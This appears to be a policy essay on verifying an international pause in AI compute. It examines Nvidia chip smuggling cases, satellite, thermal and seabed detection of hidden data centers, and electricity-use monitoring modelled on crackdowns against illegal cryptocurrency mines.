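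Checking more serial numbers would not have solved this problem. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) puts the number of servers involved in an inspection at 2,107, and the label on every one could have matched. If all the servers were fake, switching on a single one would have exposed the fraud. If the smugglers had kept 5% of the real servers as decoys, the chance that three randomly chosen servers would all be real is 0.05^3, or about one in 8,000. An inspector could therefore do better by testing whether three randomly chosen servers work than by checking 2,000 labels.

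A warehouse may not have the power supply to run an AI server, which is one reason smugglers might prefer storage to a fake data center. An inspector could have three boxes taken to a nearby data center and turned on there. A location check would also expose a dummy server, since the dummy can't sign a reply.

The delay is the more worrying weakness. The $510 million of servers allegedly left by mid-May 2025, but the Commerce officer didn't come until December, roughly 200 days later. In that time, 14,500 H100s at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit and ten times the Pause Button's. The same chips would need five and a half years to reach 10^27. Occasional visits might therefore be enough to enforce a very high limit, but the stricter proposals would require inspections within days or weeks of delivery.

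Investigators could choose which buyers to visit first by looking for expensive equipment that nobody is using. If an AI chip lasts four years, $510 million of idle servers lose about $11 million in value each month. An honest company may have to store hardware while it waits for a building or an electrical connection, but it can show investigators a construction site or a utility contract.

The case is also a warning against relying on the manufacturer's audits. The deception apparently targeted Supermicro's compliance team, among others, and one of the alleged organizers sat on the company's board. An auditor whose employer earns money from the sale has less reason to keep asking questions. This matters for the audit option in the Chip Security Act, because an outside inspector who tests the hardware is a better safeguard than an employee who counts boxes.

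### Following the payments and paperwork

Investigators can trace payments to smugglers, even those who fill warehouses with convincing dummies. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. In the Janford case, investigators also traced the $3.9 million to China. Earthmade's money came from closer to the stated destination. Prosecutors say it received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies based in Malaysia, the Los Angeles Times reports.

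The last of these payments would look odd even to someone who had never heard of Earthmade, because a data center normally pays for its own servers. A bank or investigator could ask why freight companies were spending so much on AI hardware. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in the Janford case, similarly asked why a Tampa realty company was sending AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand (FOX 13 News, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). Software that compared a company's registered business with its purchases might have flagged Janford earlier. It would also flag leasing companies, lenders and ordinary distributors, so someone would have to investigate each alert.

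Investigators' strongest check is to compare the records that different people hold for each sale, including the manufacturer's invoice, the payment, the export declaration and the import record in the destination country. Suppose a smuggler ships 27 servers as generic computer parts. If the declaration gives the real value, customs officers will see generic parts worth about $280,000 a box. If it gives a low value, it won't match the $7.6 million payment. To hide the difference, the smuggler also has to split or disguise the payment, which can lead to money-laundering charges.

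No single agency holds all four records. Customs services hold the declarations, banks hold the payment data, and a foreign government holds the import record and may not want to share it. Even with all four, investigators may need years. In the Lui case, the arrest came about two years after the alleged sales ended. That delay is acceptable for punishing a smuggler and perhaps for deterring the next one, but it is too long to prevent a training run that takes months. To enforce a pause, officials would have to compare the records before each shipment left and hold any shipment whose records didn't match.

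### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published estimates have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's newer median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents for all years through 2025. The two estimates use different units and periods, so the larger number doesn't by itself show that smuggling has grown.

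Epoch AI estimates that smuggling added somewhere between about 25% and more than 100% to the compute that China bought legally or made itself. That range is too wide to settle whether the controls have worked.

For a rough comparison from the court cases, the diverted Supermicro servers, Gatekeeper, Janford and Earthmade together come to the equivalent of about 27,500 H100s at the price used above, or roughly 4% of Epoch AI's median. If every server in the $2.5 billion of Supermicro orders went to China, the total would be about 84,000, or 13%. These totals are generous because they assume the allegations are true and include some Gatekeeper chips that never arrived, though they also undercount the newer chips in Supermicro's servers.

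Either most smuggling has not reached these courts or the estimates are too high. The first seems more likely to explain most of the gap, because cases take a couple of years to surface and the four here come only from American prosecutors. But a few large schemes could make up much of the trade, so the gap does not necessarily mean there are ten more cases like Supermicro.

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has long played down the problem. He said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, a claim that Hsu's guilty plea alone is enough to refute. He also once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and won't fit in a backpack. That is true of a full rack, but the alleged smugglers used freight companies, and much of the hardware in these cases came as separate servers or individual chips.

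Nvidia now makes a more defensible argument, that smuggling isn't worthwhile. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", as NDTV Profit reports. A spokesman, John Rizzo, had earlier said that data centers are too complex to build easily from smuggled products, for which Nvidia provides no support or repairs (Maruccia quotes him). Losing Nvidia's software help could handicap an inexperienced buyer, but losing repairs probably wouldn't. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a cluster of 14,500 chips would lose about 65 a year, and the owner could buy spares.

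### What would change under a pause

Today's smugglers compete with legal supply. A Chinese company can apply for licensed H200s, buy Huawei's chips or rent computing power abroad, so it has little reason to pay several times the normal price for a smuggled server. A pause would close or restrict all of these routes, which would raise the price of an unregistered chip.

Higher prices make seizures less of a deterrent. Leaving aside shipping costs and the risk of prison, a smuggler breaks even when

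share of shipments seized = 1 − purchase price ÷ selling price

If a chip costs $35,000 and sells for $52,500, the smuggler loses money once officials seize more than a third of the shipments. If it sells for $175,000, five times the purchase price, the smuggler loses money only if they seize more than 80%. None of the public cases suggests that any customs service comes close to that rate. Prison sentences would therefore have to provide much of the deterrence, and sentences as short as a year and a day would weaken it.

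The price would matter less under a low threshold. Eighty H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, would cost $14 million at the inflated price, which many companies and almost any government could afford. The 80,000 needed for 10^27 FLOP would cost $14 billion, and a purchase that large would be hard to hide from bankers as well as customs officers.

Smugglers would also need a new source of chips. In the main American cases, they posed as legitimate customers and bought hardware through ordinary commercial channels. That would stop working if the authorities approved every transfer and inspectors watched the chips go into a declared facility. The remaining sources would be people and businesses that already have access to chips, such as a technician who reports working servers as broken or a repair depot that returns the wrong boards. Because 80 chips are worth $14 million, a smuggler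 could offer a bribe larger than most technicians earn in a lifetime.

If Beijing joined a pause, demand for smuggled chips would probably fall among ordinary businesses. A Chinese company that uses smuggled chips now has broken American law, but its own government may buy from the same smugglers. Under a pause, Beijing would have a duty to search that company's data center, and the company couldn't openly sell anything it trained there. Chinese companies seem to respond to pressure from Beijing. Maruccia reported in 2025 that the authorities had allegedly told technology firms to stop using foreign AI chips.

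The remaining buyers would be the most determined, including secret state programs. Police and customs officers are used to opponents who worry about profit and prison, but a state program has little reason to worry about either. A government that smuggled for itself could bring chips in on military cargo flights, which foreign customs officers can't inspect, and tell its banks not to disclose the payments.

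## Finding data centers by their buildings and heat

Running a large number of smuggled chips requires a building, a large power supply and cooling equipment, and a satellite can photograph all three without the host country's permission. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites and sensors its national technical means. These work well on data centers that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and poorly on much smaller ones. They are also better at checking a suspected site than at finding an unknown one.

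Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments report and to plan inspections. They suggest that an AI agreement could also include a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, like the one in the START nuclear treaty.

### What a data center looks like from above

A data center is easiest to notice during construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual construction sequence: site clearing, foundations, steel, roofing, then power and cooling equipment. Before the roof goes on, an image of the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the builder plans to install.

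The finished hall is a poor clue, because a big box with a flat, pale roof could just as well be a warehouse. Analysts therefore look at what surrounds it. A warehouse has trucks and loading areas along its edges. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute maps AI data centers, looks for a combination of three other things:

- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangular units in a row beside the building.
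- The substation that connects the site to the grid is typically a gray slab with transformers and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building, and the same can be true in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates.
- Cooling equipment stands around the hall or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, several feet across or more. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans.

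Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but counting the fans on a chiller requires 30 centimeters or better. Cooling is the most useful of the three because it has to match the power the chips use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team starts with cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power.

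Clouds block ordinary satellite photographs, but radar satellites send out their own microwaves, so they work at night and in bad weather. They should be able to follow construction in places that are overcast for months. However, the Federation of American Scientists leaves radar to future research, so there is little public evidence of how well radar distinguishes data centers from other buildings.

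A government could afford to buy satellite images of a whole country. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost at least $144 million. The government would then have to examine the images, and repeat the search as new buildings went up. Researchers outside government start from a list of addresses instead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial and satellite images to confirm sites found in vendors' records, and warns that the images can be out of date and miss new facilities.

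### From fans to chips

Epoch begins with a candidate site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another database. Its researchers find the exact location, often with the help of a building or air quality permit, and count the cooling units. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Two calculations follow:

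IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity used by the servers and the network. The first overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The second covers the processors, memory and switches that support the AI chips. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch sets the second overhead at 1.74 times the chips' rated power. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 megawatts would run about 57,000 such chips.

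At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives these towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implies. Epoch assumes by default that a facility run by a company like Google draws at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the servers in this building could use between about 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. With the same mix of chips, this building would hold about 150,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

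The published margin of error allows a cooling unit's true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it had the true cooling capacity. Where it could compare the model with some other estimate, the model's figures were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had already tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

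That is impressive for studying the AI industry, but it leaves a lot of room for cheating at a declared facility. If Omaha held 40% more computing power than Epoch estimates, the excess would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have to find those chips from inside the building, because counting fans in satellite images would not reveal them.

Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Other sources can expose such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

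Amazon's standard data centers are a more serious problem because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each rack. That is probably right for companies in a hurry, but someone hiding a cluster could spread the chips out and pay for a bigger building.

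The last step of the calculation, from power to computing capacity, would also fail for a hidden cluster. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases. Inspectors who found an unexplained building wouldn't know its owner, and smuggled chips might be of any age. The inspectors could estimate the building's power from its cooling, but its computing capacity could still vary severalfold depending on the chips.

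### Why the coverage figures differ

Epoch AI launched its map of data centers with 13 American sites that held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of what chipmakers had delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By December 3, 2026, it estimated that the map covered 46%. The 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use is therefore out of date, although it still appears in newer work.

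Part of the increase comes from Epoch widening its search to more sites, including some outside the United States. Very large sites, which Epoch looks for first, also opened during 2026. But the world's stock of chips kept growing, which lowers the percentage located unless researchers find the new chips at least as fast. The earlier figure of 2.5 million would be about 12% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

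The 46% figure is uncertain because nobody knows the exact total, and Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure also depends on Epoch's coverage, which mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the biggest ones, although many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

This evidence doesn't establish the odds of finding a hidden cluster. Most of the unmapped half belongs to companies that aren't hiding it, and it would show up in declarations and sales records. But the half that Epoch has mapped consists largely of sites whose owners announced them or filed for permits, and the owner of a secret site would do neither.

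### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists used two case studies to test what images add to such leads. The case studies' author also contributed to Epoch's map, so the two projects are not independent.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in October 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth. In April 2025 it said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion that August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

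Under a pause, the same comparison could show whether a government had stopped building a site as agreed. It would have been less useful for discovering Ajman. An image from May 2024, before any announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have been for almost any kind of project.

The second site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation in the images was about as big as the larger one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility's plans for the site matched this estimate. The cooling equipment was less informative. Epoch's estimates for Colossus range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

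Local residents got more use out of the pictures of xAI's Colossus data center than the analysts did. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from an aircraft hired for the purpose showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and it later won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The images were decisive because the permit limited the number of turbines, which stand outdoors, whereas a compute threshold limits what chips do inside a building, which no photograph of Colossus could show.

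Aircraft and drones can also take much sharper pictures than satellites, from an angle that shows the sides of a building. But the pictures still show only the outside, and a government with something to hide can close its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

### How the signs fade with size

Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images, provides the main evidence on how small a site can be before it goes unrecognized in those images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in Clymer's sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

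Four misses are too few to put the limit at exactly 10 megawatts. The program found every larger facility in the analysis, but even if it had found 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. As far as the published account shows, none of the sites was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

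A nationwide search would depend on the classifier's false-positive rate, which the paper does not report. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to consider and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings, perhaps to find one cluster. At a rate of 0.01%, they would have to rule out 100, which is manageable.

A limit near 10 megawatts makes physical sense because cooling equipment changes with size. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, and its last column assumes 40% utilization, as before.

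| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Training possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large buildings | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

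Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The operator could use air-cooled chillers instead, as even the huge halls at Abilene do. But a typical chiller removes roughly a megawatt of heat, so the building would need about ten, which would also look odd.

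A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only one or two chillers, and a small building with a chiller on its roof is unremarkable. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with the kind of air conditioning found on shops and offices. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year would take a cluster well above the size that satellites can pick out, but a cluster well below that size could break a ban at 10^25 or 10^24 in the same time.

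A cheater could also split a big cluster among small buildings. Companies already spread single data centers across several buildings, and Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each would look like ten ordinary businesses, though the operator would have to connect them with fast fiber and might lose some efficiency.

Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch expects the Omaha site to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by 2028. A 10-megawatt building would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the site's current ratio of computing to power, and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. If satellites can find only buildings above 10 megawatts, the computing capacity of the largest cluster they miss will nearly triple in two years, even if nobody gets better at hiding.

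### What heat images add

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Infrared cameras measure surface temperature, so they can show whether a completed building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range throughout the day. An ordinary roof warms in the sun and cools after dark, while chips and their cooling systems run all night.

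Finding a data center by its heat depends first on the resolution of the thermal images. The thermal sensor on Landsat 8, an American satellite with free images, has pixels 100 meters across, so a building of 2,000 square meters fills a fifth of one. If the building were 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would appear about 2 degrees warmer, and a dark roof or a parking lot could have the same effect. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The same building would cover about 160 of its pixels, but a shipping container would cover only two or three.

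Journalists at the Pulitzer Center reported that 25 years of coarse thermal satellite images show a heat island at the Antel data center in Pando, Uruguay. The blogger Masley, criticizing a paper that made similar claims about other data centers, argues that those centers look hot from space simply because they are buildings, which are warmer than the fields they replaced. His objection is a good one for enforcement, because a warehouse built on grass would also produce a warm patch. Inspectors should compare a suspected data center with other buildings of the same size, preferably at night.

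SatVu makes much bolder claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which tells investors that the company's images can reveal when a data center goes live and which chillers and substation units are under load. The article calls this a "continuous thermal audit" that works in any weather, but infrared cameras can't see through cloud. It also appeared more than two months before HotSat-2 was in orbit. Its main example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which shows that the camera can see machinery at work, but also that an AI cluster's heat looks like that of other computers.

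How often a satellite returns matters as much as how sharp its pictures are. Landsat 8 passes over the same place every 16 days. SatVu has said that a future constellation could make up to 20 visits a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. An operator who knew the orbits and switched the chips off for an hour around each pass would lose about 4% of the cluster's computing time with one pass a day, and more than 80% with 20.

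Each of SatVu's images covers 16 square kilometers, so a thermal survey of all of China would take about 600,000 of them. The images are therefore better for checking a list of suspect buildings than for searching the whole country. An operator might keep a cluster off that list by putting it beside a steelworks or power station, or by piping its heat into a river.

### Mines, caves and the seabed

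Building underground hides the data hall, but its heat still has to come out through vents or water pipes, and someone has to dig the space. A cavity with 2,000 square meters of floor and a five-meter ceiling requires removing 10,000 cubic meters of rock, roughly a thousand truckloads. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have several ways to detect underground construction using geophysical MASINT, the intelligence term for methods such as measuring vibrations in the ground. Neither they nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data center such methods could find. An old mine would need little digging, and trucks and power lines would not look unusual at a working mine.

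Seawater would cool a data center on the seabed for free and hide it from cameras. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that inspectors would struggle to find data centers there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), the most careful study of the idea, considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods about 35 meters down. The pods would be spread over 2 to 9 hectares and draw 150 to 200 megawatts in total.

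Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers drawing 240 kilowatts on the seabed off Orkney for two years. The Chinese company Highlander runs a 2.3-megawatt site near Shanghai, but part of it is above water.

The heat from even the full 200 megawatts would probably escape notice. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water has to move to carry it away:

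minimum current = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × cluster width × mixing depth)

A current of 0.17 meters per second would keep an underwater cluster from warming the sea surface by more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Most open coasts have faster currents than that. This estimate assumes that the cluster is 100 meters wide and that its heat mixes through the top 10 meters of water, where each cubic meter takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree. In a still lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a cheater would avoid lakes. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases far more heat, and releases it at the surface. HotSat-2 doesn't help much because its camera lacks the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately.

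Listening works a little better. A floating microphone might pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers, at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so inspectors would have to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm that they had found a cluster, and the agreement would have to permit this.

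Building the cluster is much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. The ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Teague and colleagues suppose that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods, few enough for satellites to watch. These checks fail if the builder finishes before the agreement begins, so monitoring the ships and yards would have to start early.

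Repairs would still attract attention. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many of these wouldn't need a technician, and Natick's servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land. But loose or dusty optical connections are a common fault, and someone usually has to fix them by hand. An operator could install many expensive spares instead, or keep sending ships to the same place.

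Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. This is convincing for a cluster of 100,000 chips but less so for a small one. Eight hundred H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in a year, would draw about 1.2 megawatts and might fit in a single pod. At the rate Meta had interruptions, they would have one every two or three days. One pod needs one crane barge and a modest cable, and could pass for a research project.

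Cheats would be more likely to use an old factory than to build at sea. Teague and colleagues consider a disguised industrial building the easiest option, because servers can arrive in ordinary deliveries and workers don't attract attention. If the factory already has a substation and cooling towers, before-and-after images may show no change, and investigators would have to ask why it uses so much electricity.

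## Finding clusters by unexplained electricity use

A cheater can hide a cluster in an old factory, but the chips will still need electricity, and a training run of a given size needs roughly the same amount however long it takes. An H100 draws about one kilowatt and, at 40% utilization, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so:

FLOP per kilowatt-hour = 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18

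A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 700,000 kilowatt-hours, whether 80 chips run for a year or 1,000 chips run for a month. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $70,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million kilowatt-hours, and one of 10^27 takes 700 million. With the newer chips that Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10^24 FLOP would take about 300,000 kilowatt-hours.

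Wasil and colleagues propose using this kind of conversion to judge whether a data center is larger than an agreement allows, but caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Inspectors also have to know which building to measure, and utility bills don't normally show whether a customer is using the electricity for AI.

### What a cluster looks like on a meter

Most businesses use much more electricity by day than at night, while a cluster runs around the clock. Engineers measure how steady a load is by its load factor:

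load factor = average load ÷ highest load

An office that peaks at 500 kilowatts and averages 250 has a load factor of 50%. A busy cluster would have a load factor much closer to 100%, as would cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock, such as paper mills and smelters.

Training can add sharp swings to this steady load. The chips in a large run calculate together, then exchange results over the network. Their power use drops while they wait for the exchange and jumps when they resume calculating. Suppose 1,000 chips repeatedly draw one megawatt for four seconds, then 600 kilowatts for one second. A fast sensor on the supply line would detect a jump of 400 kilowatts every five seconds, which no cold store produces. An hourly meter would show only a steady 920 kilowatt-hours each hour.

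Ordinary billing data would therefore not show the clearest sign of training, though it might show longer stops after faults. At the rate of interruptions Meta had while training Llama 3, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days. But an owner could smooth the load with batteries, or give the chips pointless calculations while they wait. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. They add that it might be feasible if temporary access to the code gave inspectors correctly labeled examples to compare. Inspectors can't get such examples from a building they haven't found.

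### Meters, substations and the grid

The records that could reveal a hidden cluster exist at three levels, and different organizations usually hold them.

| Level | What the instruments record | Who normally holds the data | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meter | One customer's use, by the month or the hour | The utility that sends the bill | A steady load that doesn't fit the customer's business |
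| Substation or local transformer | Total power sent to a street or industrial estate | The local network operator | Power that no customer's meter accounts for |
| Whole grid | Power plant output and flows between regions | The grid operator or energy ministry | Growth that declared facilities don't explain |

An authority would use meter records to list every customer with a large, steady load, remove the declared facilities, and compare each remaining customer's consumption with what its registered business should need. Using 700,000 kilowatt-hours a month may be normal for a frozen-food warehouse, but a furniture warehouse would have to explain it. Iran's Mehr News lists similar signs of hidden cryptocurrency mines: a sharp and lasting rise in load, use around the clock, and a mismatch between a property's registered purpose and its consumption.

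Substation data allows a different comparison:

unexplained energy = energy through the transformer − energy on customers' meters − normal losses

If an average of 200 kilowatts flows through a transformer, the customers' meters account for 110, and the wires lose 10, then 80 kilowatts are unaccounted for, enough to run 80 H100s. But this gap appears only if someone is stealing the power. If the operator pays for it, the meter records it, and inspectors would have to find the cluster in the meter readings.

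National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal one building. Malaysian data centers used 710 megawatts in 2025, up from 405 the year before, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027*. A hidden 10-megawatt cluster would be about 3% of that increase. Wasil and colleagues point to economists who questioned China's reported growth because it didn't match its electricity use. That method can test a claim about a whole economy, but finding 10,000 chips with it would require very exact declarations.

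All of this depends on honest records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could withhold or fake. For instance, it could have the utility list a cluster as a paper mill. Inspectors could test that claim by asking how much paper the mill sells. Wasil and colleagues also mention obtaining grid data through espionage or placing devices to measure grid activity, but neither would easily cover every town in a large country.

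### The search for illegal cryptocurrency mines

The closest precedent is the search for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Miners run specialized computers day and night to earn digital coins, and many hide the machines to avoid paying for power. Malaysia has published some of the most detailed figures. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, and lost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025).

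TNB uses a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises to plan inspections. Its smart meters can reveal tampering, and a pilot project puts meters on local transformers to find missing energy. *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) describes drones that scan for unusual heat and handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Some investigations began when neighbors complained about strange bird sounds, which were recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines.

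These methods can find quite small sites. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. If each machine drew three kilowatts, the figure an Iranian utility uses, the average raid would have shut down about 75 kilowatts of load. This is close to what 80 H100s draw and far too little for satellites to spot.

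The result is encouraging, but it comes mostly from catching people who steal electricity. Malaysia has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining, according to Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025), and the offense is tampering with or bypassing meters. Miners steal because electricity is their main running cost. Someone with $2.8 million worth of H100s would lose relatively little by paying a $70,000 electricity bill to avoid attention.

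Some searches are also much faster than others. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor arrested three men who had allegedly run 71 machines at four premises for about a month (The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026)). Other mines seem to have lasted longer. Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000* reports on landlords near the city of Kuantan who learned of alleged mines in their houses only when TNB wrote to them. One had rented out his house about six months earlier, and another had rented hers out for two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, so even a search as fast as the one in Johor could come too late to prevent a training run of that size.

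The first of those landlords had met his tenant once and received the rent through a cash deposit machine. TNB first claimed more than RM500,000 from him, then cut the claim to RM100,000, which he says he still can't pay. His case shows that electricity records can lead officials to a building without identifying who used it. Across the country, the 3,049 raids led to only 629 arrests.

It is hard to tell whether Malaysia is reducing electricity theft by Bitcoin miners. Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent* reports that recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, but better detection would also raise the count. It is no easier to tell from the loss figures. In the state of Melaka, Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reports losses of RM10.46 million from 30 cases in 2024 and RM29.63 million from 85 cases in 2025. Both years average almost exactly RM349,000 per case,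 so TNB may be multiplying cases by a standard amount rather than measuring each theft.

Estimates from Iran suggest that searches miss most illegal mining machines. Mehr News reports that authorities found 35,000 of them at 3,813 sites in roughly ten months to January 2026, or about nine per site. In the attic of one home near Tehran, 45 machines were drawing 56 kilowatts. Mehr News also cites an estimate that at least three times as many machines as inspectors found may still be running, in which case inspectors found at most a quarter. Another estimate puts illegal mining at 3,000 megawatts. At three kilowatts per machine, that would be a million machines, and the 35,000 found would be about 3% of the total.

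Iranian officials have relied partly on tips to find illegal crypto mining, and in June 2026 they were offering rewards for them (Combs 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*). Tehran province's utility now plans a map that combines locations with consumption data, so that inspectors can look for suspicious loads without waiting for tips.

After China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021, many operators moved to the United States. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (US Energy Information Administration, 2024) reports that the American share of global mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later, though some mining may have continued in China. A ban can evidently drive out large, visible sites, but these figures don't show how many small ones Chinese officials found. If only some countries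 joined a compute pause, chips might move to countries outside it in the same way.

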